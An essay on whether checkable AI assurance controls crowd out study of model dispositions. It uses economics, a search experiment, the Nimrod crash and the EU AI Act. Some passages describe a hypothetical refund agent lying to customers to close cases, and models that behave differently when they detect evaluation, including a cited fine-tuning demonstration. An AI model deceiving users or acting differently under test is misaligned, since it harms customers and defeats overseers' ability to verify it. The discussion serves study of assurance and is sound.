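# The streetlight effect in AI assurance: whether checkable controls crowd out the study of model dispositions

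## What the worry claims

The streetlight effect is a bias in research where people search where looking is easiest instead of where the thing they want is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a policeman who helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there, the man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The joke goes back at least to the 1920s. In a Persian version, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. By 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan was using the joke to criticize social scientists, under the name "the principle of the drunkard's search".

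In AI, the joke applies to assurance, the work of using tests, audits, certificates or structured arguments to give others justified confidence that a system is safe. Regulators, auditors and compliance teams need evidence they can check, so they ask for documents, logs, stop buttons and test scores. The worry is that they learn a lot about the equipment around a model but little about what the model tends to do, especially when nobody is testing it.

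### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent can pay up to €200 on its own, and a human employee must approve anything above that. The shop's software logs every payment and message. An auditor can confirm all of this in an afternoon by requesting a €201 refund and seeing that it is held for approval, matching twenty log entries against bank records, and asking the approver for last week's decisions. The limit, the log and the approval step are checkable controls, meaning safeguards or procedures whose presence an outsider can confirm from documents, logs or a simple test.

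Now suppose the shop rates the agent by the number of cases it closes. The agent could close a case by telling a customer that the return period has ended when a week remains. Whether it would do so is a question about its disposition, meaning what a model tends to do across situations, including ones nobody has tested. EU documents and many papers call this "propensity". The spending limit wouldn't prevent the lie, because denying a refund moves no money, and the approver would never see the case. The log would contain the lie, and an auditor who checked the conversation against the shop's return rules could catch it. But reading a log takes much more work than confirming that one exists, and even a careful reading covers only the customers who have already written in. An agent that can be trusted not to mislead people has dispositional safety, which is different from the safety that comes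 from what the limit and the approver stop it from doing.

The distinction between controls and dispositions is less sharp than the example suggests. A spending limit also has to hold in untested cases, since nobody tries every amount from €201 upwards. But an engineer can read the few lines of code that enforce the limit and see why it holds for every amount, which nobody can yet do with a large model's weights.

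### Why a disposition is harder to check

A test of the refund agent shows what the agent did in the test, but the auditor wants to know what it would do in other cases. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this inference as a problem of statistical identification. Let θ specify how a model behaves in every possible exchange. A test regime E covers only a finite set of exchanges, and each θ implies a probability distribution P(θ) over the results a tester can see. If a different specification θ′ implies the same distribution, so that P(θ) = P(θ′), no way of scoring the results can tell the two apart, even though they may differ completely in exchanges outside E.

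An auditor might test two refund agents in 500 trial conversations each. One agent never misleads anyone, while the other misleads only customers who write in halting English about items over €150. If no trial included such a customer, the auditor cannot use the transcripts to tell the agents apart.

Any inspector who works from samples faces that difficulty, and wider sampling eases it. Wider sampling helps much less if the model behaves differently under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Santos-Grueiro considers models whose behaviour depends on a signal that correlates with the test. For the refund agent, this might be an order number that matches no real order, and extra trials that carry the same signal would add little. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, which complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled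 an evaluation and less reliably when they only implied one. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often models do it without such training. The general result also assumes a model flexible enough to hold both patterns of behaviour and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs.

Tests can reveal a bad tendency, but ruling one out is difficult. A single transcript with a lie in it shows that the agent sometimes lies. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which uses Aristotle's idea of character to make a similar point about sampled behaviour, grants that no account of a system's inner character can vindicate it if it keeps causing harm. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) hold that behavioural tests are enough to bound a model's bias or to show that it has some capability,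 but not enough to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

### Four claims

The streetlight charge runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Assessors favour checkable controls over the study of dispositions.
2. They favour these controls because they can check them.
3. This takes effort away from the study of dispositions.
4. The neglected part matters for safety.

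Claim 1 can mostly be tested by counting what laws require, what audit reports contain and how auditors spend their hours. It fails if dispositions get a comparable share. Seth and Sankarapu offer a partial count. They list 21 governance instruments and look closely at seven, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. In all seven, the accepted evidence consists of behavioural tests, in most cases alongside documents. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so the count is provisional. By their reading, lawmakers increasingly want assurance about dispositional properties, including hidden objectives, but accept thin evidence for them. Claim 1 could therefore fail on a count of the properties that laws target and still hold on a count of the evidence they accept, which is the better test of what assessors do. Even then, people differ on what the streetlight covers.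 Seth and Sankarapu place behavioural tests inside the light and the model's internals outside it, whereas for a compliance team used to checking paperwork, a serious test of how the refund agent treats customers would already fall outside it.

Claim 2 is about motive, but an auditor may ask for a spending limit simply because spending limits work. The claim would be more plausible if assessors kept demanding an easily verified control after learning that it does little, and less plausible if they dropped it or insisted on a valuable safeguard that is awkward to verify. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" made of three pressures, namely speed to market, competition between states and the convenience of easy proxies. Only the last is a streetlight effect. They present the three together as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but do not claim to have proved a cause.

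Support is somewhat better for the general mechanism in research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare two kinds of social bias in language models. Developers can easily spot a model's openly harmful statements about a group and train them away, while subtler associations survive the training. A policy that waits for evidence will therefore tend to neglect whatever is hard to study. This makes claim 2 plausible for auditors, but it is an argument about research and policy in general, not an observation of auditors at work.

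Claim 3 is the hardest to show. The drunk searches alone, so any time he spends under the lamp is time he can't spend in the park, but an industry has many searchers. The person who checks the refund agent's approval records would probably not otherwise be studying deception in language models, and a new rule may bring in new money. Crowding out means that more effort on one task causes less effort on another, which is a stronger claim than neglect. To show it, we need to know how much work on dispositions there would have been without the demand for controls. A good test would track firms before and after a new rule took effect, compare them with similar firms the rule didn't cover, and see whether staff and money moved from dispositions to controls. The claim would fail if work on dispositions held steady or grew alongside the controls. It might well grow, since logs can also be used to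 study behaviour.

Crowding out is hard to distinguish from other causes of a shift in research. Seth and Sankarapu report that outside testing of model behaviour has grown while some large laboratories, Google DeepMind in particular, have retreated from ambitious interpretability, which tries to work out in full how a model computes its answers. But they also cite experiments in which a favoured interpretability method did worse than simpler ones, so the researchers may have left because the method disappointed them, whether or not outside testing had grown.

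Accidents would support claim 4 if every control worked as designed and the harm came from the model's own tendencies. The claim would be weaker if controls kept harm low whatever the model was inclined to do, or if, as some writers hold, safety is not a property of models. Claim 4 also determines whether searching under the lamp is a mistake. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, points out that a person who knows the wallet fell in the dark alley is wasting time under the lamp, while a person who has no idea where it fell does well to start there, provided they are prepared to search the alley later. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) adds that scientists, unlike drunks, can build equipment for searching the dark. Seth and Sankarapu propose something similar, in which outside verifiers would run linear probes, simple classifiers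 trained on a model's internal activations, and publish whether the developer's results hold up. If that worked, part of a disposition would become checkable, and assessors would have less need to choose between checking controls and studying dispositions.

### Who has made the charge

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) applies the streetlight joke to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what humans intend. It argues that most of them work on easy problems instead of the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive. Wentworth's first explanation is selection. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends some months on how to get a model to report what it knows even when the sensors humans rely on have been tampered with. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and leaves for other work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal to oversee models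 by having them argue against each other. He gets small, tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. When this happens across a field, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob. The second explanation is that individuals avoid the hard problem. A newcomer glimpses it, sees no way to approach it, turns away, and afterwards finds a reason why the easier problem was worth doing.

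The post is weaker as evidence than as a hypothesis. Wentworth assumes that the field is searching under the streetlight and says that the aim is not to persuade doubters. Wentworth also concedes that the same selection would occur if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. The post therefore offers a mechanism for something like claim 2, applied to researchers, but leaves claim 4 to arguments made elsewhere.

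Replies in the comments mostly criticised that gap. Leo Gao accepted that much alignment work fits the description but objected to writing off the field. Gao recalled that critics had long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence, and said they were wrong because progress on a hard problem often does not look like direct work on its core. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but some is good. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work is what spreads. Gao replied that influential papers on language models had drawn little attention when they came out, so popularity was a bad guide in that field too. The two came closest to agreement on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Wentworth thought most of that work was poor too, usually because of the streetlight effect,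 but saw less pressure favouring poor work there and thought the field might reach the core problems if it had about ten times as long.

A later, harsher reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. In an earlier comment, the same reviewer had described the opposite failure, in which researchers persist with an approach that is going nowhere, and had noted that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. This last point is the strongest objection, because nobody in the exchange could say with authority which problems were the hard ones, and without that it is hard to prove that any particular researcher is streetlighting. A more favourable reviewer still found the account of flinching insightful, and it may well describe some people accurately.

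Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) make a different criticism in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*: oversight of AI rests largely on measurement (benchmarks, adversarial testing and evaluation frameworks), and developers and models adapt to whatever evaluators measure. Their "measurement trap" is an old observation, credited to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their main precedent is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. From AI, they cite benchmark questions that leaked into GPT-4's training data, after which a higher score might reflect only familiarity with the questions. They go too far in saying that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, because a model whose weights are fixed before an outside test begins learns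 nothing lasting from it. The leaked benchmarks show a slower route, in which test questions reach a model through its developer's training data.

Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and say that far more resources go to assessing systems before release than to monitoring them afterwards. This imbalance fits claim 3 but does not show that one activity took resources from the other. Their remedies include several competing metrics in place of a single score, expiry dates for benchmarks, and structured reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask whom a system is harming. The reviews might reveal a good deal about dispositions, but an auditor short of time could check only the minutes and attendance lists.

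The two critiques are directed at different people. Wentworth blames researchers and those who recruit and fund them, and proposes recruiting people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. Gasser and colleagues blame how evaluators, developers and regulators have built oversight. Evidence for one critique is therefore not evidence for the other. An auditor's preference for logs does not explain why a young researcher avoids a hard problem, and recruiting the people Wentworth wants would not change what a regulator accepts as proof.

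## Evidence from outside AI: an economic model, an experiment and an aircraft safety case

In AI, it is hard to observe whether the demand for checkable controls takes effort away from the study of dispositions. Economists have a standard model for the more general question of what happens to one kind of work when somebody starts rewarding another.

### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills that standardised exams cover. The usual economic model of the time could not represent the critics' worry, because it described a worker with a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several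 tasks, some of which the employer could measure better than others.

A version with two tasks and a simple cost function is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the online shop whose AI handles refunds has a small compliance team. The team puts effort e₁ into checkable work, such as documenting the spending limit and the approval step, and effort e₂ into finding out whether the AI misleads customers. Each unit of effort brings the team a reward, w₁ for the checkable work and w₂ for the other. These rewards need not be money, and w₂ might simply be the team's own wish to see customers treated fairly. The team chooses e₁ and e₂ to make the following as large as possible:

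w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ − (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − g·e₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder for the team than the hour before. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, the tasks are what economists call substitutes, and work on one makes the other harder. This happens when the same two people have to do both and get tired. If g is negative, the tasks are complements, and work on one makes the other easier. For instance, setting up a log also gives the team conversations to read.

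At the team's best choice, a little more effort on either task would cost exactly what it brings in. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives:

w₁ = e₁ + g·e₂

w₂ = e₂ + g·e₁

The second equation means that e₂ = w₂ − g·e₁. Putting that into the first gives w₁ = (1 − g²)e₁ + g·w₂, and so:

e₁ = (w₁ − g·w₂)/(1 − g²)

e₂ = (w₂ − g·w₁)/(1 − g²)

The reward for checkable work, w₁, appears in the formula for e₂ with −g in front of it. As long as the team does some of both tasks, the sign of g therefore settles whether a higher w₁ reduces the other work, increases it or leaves it alone. Suppose w₂ stays at 0.5 while a new rule raises w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9:

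| How the tasks interact | Checkable work (e₁) | Uncheckable work (e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.33 → 0.87 | 0.33 → 0.07 |
| No interaction (g = 0) | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.00 → 1.53 | 1.00 → 1.27 |

When the tasks compete, the team almost stops studying whether the AI misleads people, although nobody has cut the reward for doing so. At w₁ = 1 it would stop completely. The team's total effort rises from 0.67 to 0.93, so a manager who tracked only effort would think the rule had worked. When the tasks help each other, the same rule increases the uncheckable work by about a quarter.

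Crowding out therefore depends on whether the tasks compete, which has to be established for each firm and depends partly on how the firm is organised. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should assign the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, then give the first worker strong incentives and the second weak ones. A developer could likewise keep its compliance staff separate from the people who study the model's behaviour. The tasks would then no longer compete for the same person's time, though the two groups could still compete for the same budget.

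### Why employers reward the unclear task weakly

An employer who cares about both tasks might be expected to raise w₂ as well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the obstacle is noise. The employer cannot see effort, only a signal that equals effort plus a random error with variance σ². A worker whose pay follows the signal bears the luck along with the effort. Most people dislike that, so the employer has to pay them extra to accept it. The extra cost is r·w²σ²/2, where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, and because w enters as a square, doubling the reward quadruples this cost. If the tasks do not interact, the best reward works out as:

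w = B/(1 + r·c·σ²)

Here B is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, and c is the rate at which extra effort gets harder for the worker. With B, r and c all equal to 1, the best reward is 1 for a perfect measure, 0.5 when the error variance is 1, and only 0.1 when it is 9. A test of honesty that often fails honest systems and passes dishonest ones has a large error variance (σ²), so a sensible employer would tie little reward to it, even if they thought lying to customers mattered more than overspending. If assessors do favour controls because they can check them, there may be an innocent explanation. They may know that the other task matters and still have no good way to reward it.

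If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, any effort on it has to come from the worker's own motives, and the only thing left to adjust is w₁. With the simple cost function used above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best w₁ becomes:

w₁ = (B₁ − g·B₂)/(1 + r·σ₁²·(1 − g²))

Suppose both tasks are worth 1 to the employer and the first can be measured perfectly, so σ₁² = 0. The formula then reduces to w₁ = 1 − g. The employer should offer 0.5 for the checkable task if the tasks compete (g = 0.5), and 1.5, more than the task itself is worth, if they help each other (g = −0.5). A regulator deciding how hard to press for documents would similarly need at least a rough idea of g.

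In the extreme case, the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are divided between tasks. Any reward for the measured task then leads the worker to spend all their hours on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house, where the owner can easily see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, they prove that the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. The proof assumes, as earlier models did not, that people will do some work without any incentive.

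Their real-world evidence is suggestive. They cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople rather than hire independent representatives when individual sales were hard to measure. They also cite fast-food chains, where a franchise holder keeps at least 90% of sales while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus on sales or profit. Both patterns fit the model. But the evidence comes from employers who seem to have noticed the problem and arranged pay to avoid it, and a regulator who has not noticed it might set w₁ anywhere.

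### A search for gems, and for genes

Effort can also narrow when nobody's rewards change. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, working paper, 2024, revised 2025) shows how accurate information about one option can keep a group from finding a better one.

In the model, several people choose among projects over two rounds. Each project pays a low, medium or high amount, and everyone knows how common each payoff is but not which project has which. Each person who chooses a project gets its full payoff, even if others choose it too. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects paid.

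Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example with five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of paying 0, a 10% chance of paying 6 and a 20% chance of paying 15, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average. With no other information, the five people each try a different project in the first round and all move to the best one in the second. Each can expect about 14.6 over the two rounds. If somebody announces at the start that a particular project pays 6, everyone chooses it in both rounds and earns 12.

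Nobody breaks away because exploring leaves the explorer slightly worse off. A person who tries an unknown project expects 3.6 in the first round. In the second, they have a one-in-five chance of having found the 15 and otherwise go back to the 6, for an average of 7.8. The total is 11.4, which is 0.6 less than the safe 12. But if the search succeeded, the other four would each gain 9 in the second round, so their combined expected gain is 7.2. Since nobody compensates the explorer for this, everyone stays with the 6, and the chance that the group finds a 15 falls from 67% to zero.

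This happens only if the announced project is middling. People ignore a bad project and keep searching, and after a top one there is nothing better to find. The high payoff must also be rare enough that individuals won't search for it for their own benefit, but common enough that the group would gain if someone did.

To test whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants, recruited through a laboratory in Vienna. Players in groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Each person played 20 rounds of two periods. In some rounds the software revealed what one mountain contained before play began, and in others it revealed nothing.

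Revealing a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains that a group explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond to find, it made groups 56% less likely to find one. Earnings fell by only about 5%, partly because a ruby is a decent prize. With gems worth 1, 6 and 11, the model also predicts a small fall, from about 13 per player to 12. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect on earnings. Revealing a diamond raised earnings, as a share of the most the group could have earned, by 44.5 percentage points. The players were slightly less cautious than the model predicts, since some groups kept exploring after seeing a ruby and found diamonds.

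Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid nothing once more than three people had chosen it, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although it still cut exploration by roughly 20 percentage points. When a mountain could pay only one person, the early information had no significant effect on any outcome.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in medicine. They followed 3,864 diseases from 1980 to 2019 using DisGeNET, a database that links scientific publications to the genes and diseases they examine. They sorted the links between genes and diseases into low, medium and high value, based on the database's score for the strength of the evidence. If scientists had found a medium-value link for a disease before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if they had found only low-value links. Finding a medium-value link delayed the breakthrough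 by 2.8 years on average.

Two diseases illustrate the pattern. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Scientists studied that gene for years and did not find the real cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, turned up only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and identified the responsible gene in 1991, eight years before the cause of Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

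Diseases with a promising early lead might differ from the others in ways that also make them harder to solve. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study when mice have it too. Scientists tend to examine such genes first, and it is partly luck whether these are the important ones for a given disease. This second method confirmed the result, though it assumes that the overlap with mice affects later breakthroughs only through the early findings. Another weakness is that the DisGeNET score depends partly on the number of supporting publications, so a gene may score low because few people have studied it. The researchers answer that patents, approved drugs and citations in clinical work all rise with the score.

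AI assurance resembles the gem game in that every firm can use a kind of check that regulators accept, and one firm's use takes nothing from the others. A firm that develops a new test for dispositions bears the cost, while its rivals can copy whatever it publishes. A fairly good check would then hold back the search for better ones more than a useless check would, since in the game, seeing a topaz did not discourage players from exploring. The remedy would be to pay somebody to look for better checks, and the existing ones could stay in place.

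The gem game differs greatly from AI assurance, though. Every mountain was equally easy to search, so players were drawn to what they already knew to be good, not to what was easy to examine. People who accuse auditors of looking under the streetlight usually have ease of examination in mind. A single visit also revealed a gem with certainty, which no set of passed tests does for a model's disposition. Players knew the ruby's true value, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much safety an approval step provides. They were also free to choose, whereas a firm with a legal duty to keep logs has to keep them whatever it thinks of them. The game gives no basis for predicting what that firm will do with the rest of its time.

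### The Nimrod safety case

The people responsible for Britain's Nimrod aircraft did have such a duty. From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Nimrod's safety case was complete by 2005.

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. The manufacturers had installed the duct in about 1969 and increased the danger with modifications in about 1979 and 1989.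 The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, adds that as likely as not no part of the aircraft had failed, and that the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed.

According to the review's executive summary (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

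BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and later rated H73 as "tolerable".

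Some of the errors were very basic. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the safety case stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later broke out, but there was no such system. It also stated that the duct was used only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although such leaks had occurred about 30 times a year in the late 1980s and once a fortnight by 2006. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, could have corrected much of this, but they had no part in the work and few of them knew that the safety case existed.

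Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case thought they were recording what everybody already knew. In a later speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" that had grown up at the expense of real safety. He listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, including long documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, partly to justify their invoices, and audits that examined how a case was produced instead of whether it was right. He noted that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, testifying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether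 the safety case itself was adequate.

### What the paperwork displaced

By writing "at the expense of", Haddon-Cave claims that crowding out occurred, and the evidence for this is mixed. The false entry supports the claim well, because anyone who believed that a suppression system covered the bay had less reason to worry about a fire there, as the Military Aviation Authority also points out. Besides taking up time, the document did harm by making further questions seem unnecessary.

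It is less clear that the paperwork kept people from finding the hazard. The duct had been there since about 1969, and for more than thirty years, when no rule required a safety case, nobody dealt with the danger. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to find the design flaws and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. On that view, the requirement created an opportunity that the people involved wasted.

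Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes how the Ministry of Defence's priorities shifted towards financial targets after a defence review in 1998. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut the cost of its output by 20% in five years. The ministry probably moved some effort from airworthiness to savings and reorganisation, and would have done so even without a safety case.

The Nimrod is also an unusual example of the streetlight effect, because the fatal hazard was easy to see. An engineer could have opened the bay and found that it had no suppression system. The assessors instead checked something even easier, whether a document existed and had the right signatures. An AI developer's safety documents could fail in the same way, even on matters much easier to check than a model's dispositions. For example, they could describe a spending limit that is missing from the software.

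### The case for keeping safety cases

In the same speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable", and his first recommendation about them was that the ministry should retain them. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short and plain, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start by asking what could go wrong instead of assuming that the aircraft was safe. The regulator still requires them for military aircraft, under the old name. Its manual now warns that having a safety case does not reduce risk unless somebody acts on its findings.

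*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) still lists paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice, along with confirmation bias and the habit of arguing for a system's safety after engineers have finished building it. Hawkins proposes a better process for writing safety cases, in which authors actively look for ways the system might be unsafe.

Others think the Nimrod has had too much influence on the debate. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the engineer Nancy Leveson published a critique of safety cases that drew heavily on the Nimrod accident. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, replied that the Nimrod safety case was a seriously flawed example and a poor guide to others. He cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved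 how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations systematically until they wrote a safety case. In the two-task model's terms, the paperwork and the real safety work were complements in those companies.

Wilkinson had helped develop the safety case rules for North Sea oil and gas, so he is not a neutral witness. The Vectra review covered perceived benefits, as its title indicates, and companies that have paid for a safety case may want to believe it was useful. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there are few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else a company does. He also accepts her point about confirmation bias, but thinks the remedy is a capable regulator who challenges the argument. The independent adviser who was meant to challenge the Nimrod's safety case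 had not read it.

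## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Like the Nimrod's safety case, the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on people to catch what others have missed. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, meaning arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop it. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help allocate public benefits, and the safety components of some products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The online shop's refund agent probably would not be high-risk, since refunds are not on the Act's list.

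Article 14 mentions a "stop" button, but its other requirements are much harder to check. The button is an obvious target for anyone who thinks regulators focus on what is easy to check.

### What Article 14 requires

When a software company sells an employer a system that ranks job applicants, the Act calls the company the provider and the employer the deployer.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements.

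Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company might hide the ranking until a recruiter has read the application, and tell the employer how many applications a recruiter can sensibly review in a day.

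Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the people overseeing the system must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the technology's most obvious uses.

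Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of these duties have one part that an assessor can confirm in an afternoon and another that only an experiment could show:

| Duty | What an assessor can confirm | What only an experiment could show |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it, 14(4)(a) | A manual and training records exist | Overseers notice when the system goes wrong |
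| Remain aware of automation bias, 14(4)(b) | Overseers received a warning or took a course | They reject bad advice |
| Interpret the output correctly, 14(4)(c) | An explanation appears beside each score | Overseers draw the right conclusion from it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, 14(4)(d) | The override works | Overseers use it in the right cases |
| Interrupt the system, 14(4)(e) | The stop button brings it to a safe halt | Somebody presses it in time |
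| Two-person check, 14(5) | Two names appear on the record | The second person judges independently |
| Competent, supported overseers, 26(2) | Job descriptions and certificates | Staff overrule the system when that is unwelcome |

The middle column is useful. The recruiter's alertness makes no difference if the override does not work, and an engineer can establish with near certainty that it works. But a working control may still go unused. An article in The Parliament Magazine, published when the Act was still a proposal, describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in the United States in 2018. A human operator in the car could take over. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising, and it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the collision.

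The two-person rule shows how much can depend on the right-hand column. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will accept only one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second reviewer goes along with the first, both will accept one in five, but the record will contain the same two names in either case.

### How far the Act reaches the system's own behaviour

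All the entries in the right-hand column are about people. Article 14 leaves the overseer's disposition untested more than the model's, so it is a weaker example of the streetlight effect in AI than it first appears. Lawmakers wrote it to address the risk that remains after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so we have to examine those requirements to see whether the Act neglects what a system tends to do.

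Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before it goes on sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes oversight as one of the risk controls that a provider must verify under this article. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical documentation must give the system's expected accuracy, including for specific groups of people, and describe foreseeable unintended outcomes.

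These rules cover a good deal for the hiring system. For example, the provider can investigate whether it tends to rank women below equally qualified men by running thousands of old applications through it. The rules are weaker on behaviour that nobody thought to measure, because the provider chooses the metrics and the tests cover what is foreseeable. They also depend on the system behaving in use as it did in testing, which is a reasonable assumption for a program that scores application forms but a less safe one for a system built on a large language model. The developer of such a model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

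### How a standard turns the text into checks

A provider who reads that oversight must be "effective" still does not know what to build or what to show an assessor. Harmonised standards, a type of European technical standard, are supposed to fill this gap. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to *prEN 18286*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the AI quality-management standard. The people who write the standard therefore have a large say in what counts as enough evidence.

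The draft standard on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3. Guides from as late as February 2026 describe a single draft, prEN 18229-1, that was meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, and its public consultation ran until 20 August 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of prEN 18229-3, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with a comment period until 7 October.

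According to DIN's table of contents for the draft, providers would start from risk scenarios and how quickly a person would have to react, then choose among reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Some clauses cover cases in which no human could react in time, and overseers with too much to do. Others set functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. For biometric systems, the draft covers technical measures that block unreviewed matches and mechanisms that keep reviewers independent of each other.

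The document also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", separate from the one on awareness. Critics of checklists have been asking for something like this. The two clauses together take up at most one of the document's roughly 29 pages, while the functions for intervening take up about two. What the test involves will matter more than the length of the clause. A questionnaire about whether overseers trust the system too much would be cheap but nearly useless, for reasons that a large experiment makes clear. A trial with planted errors would cost more but be more useful.

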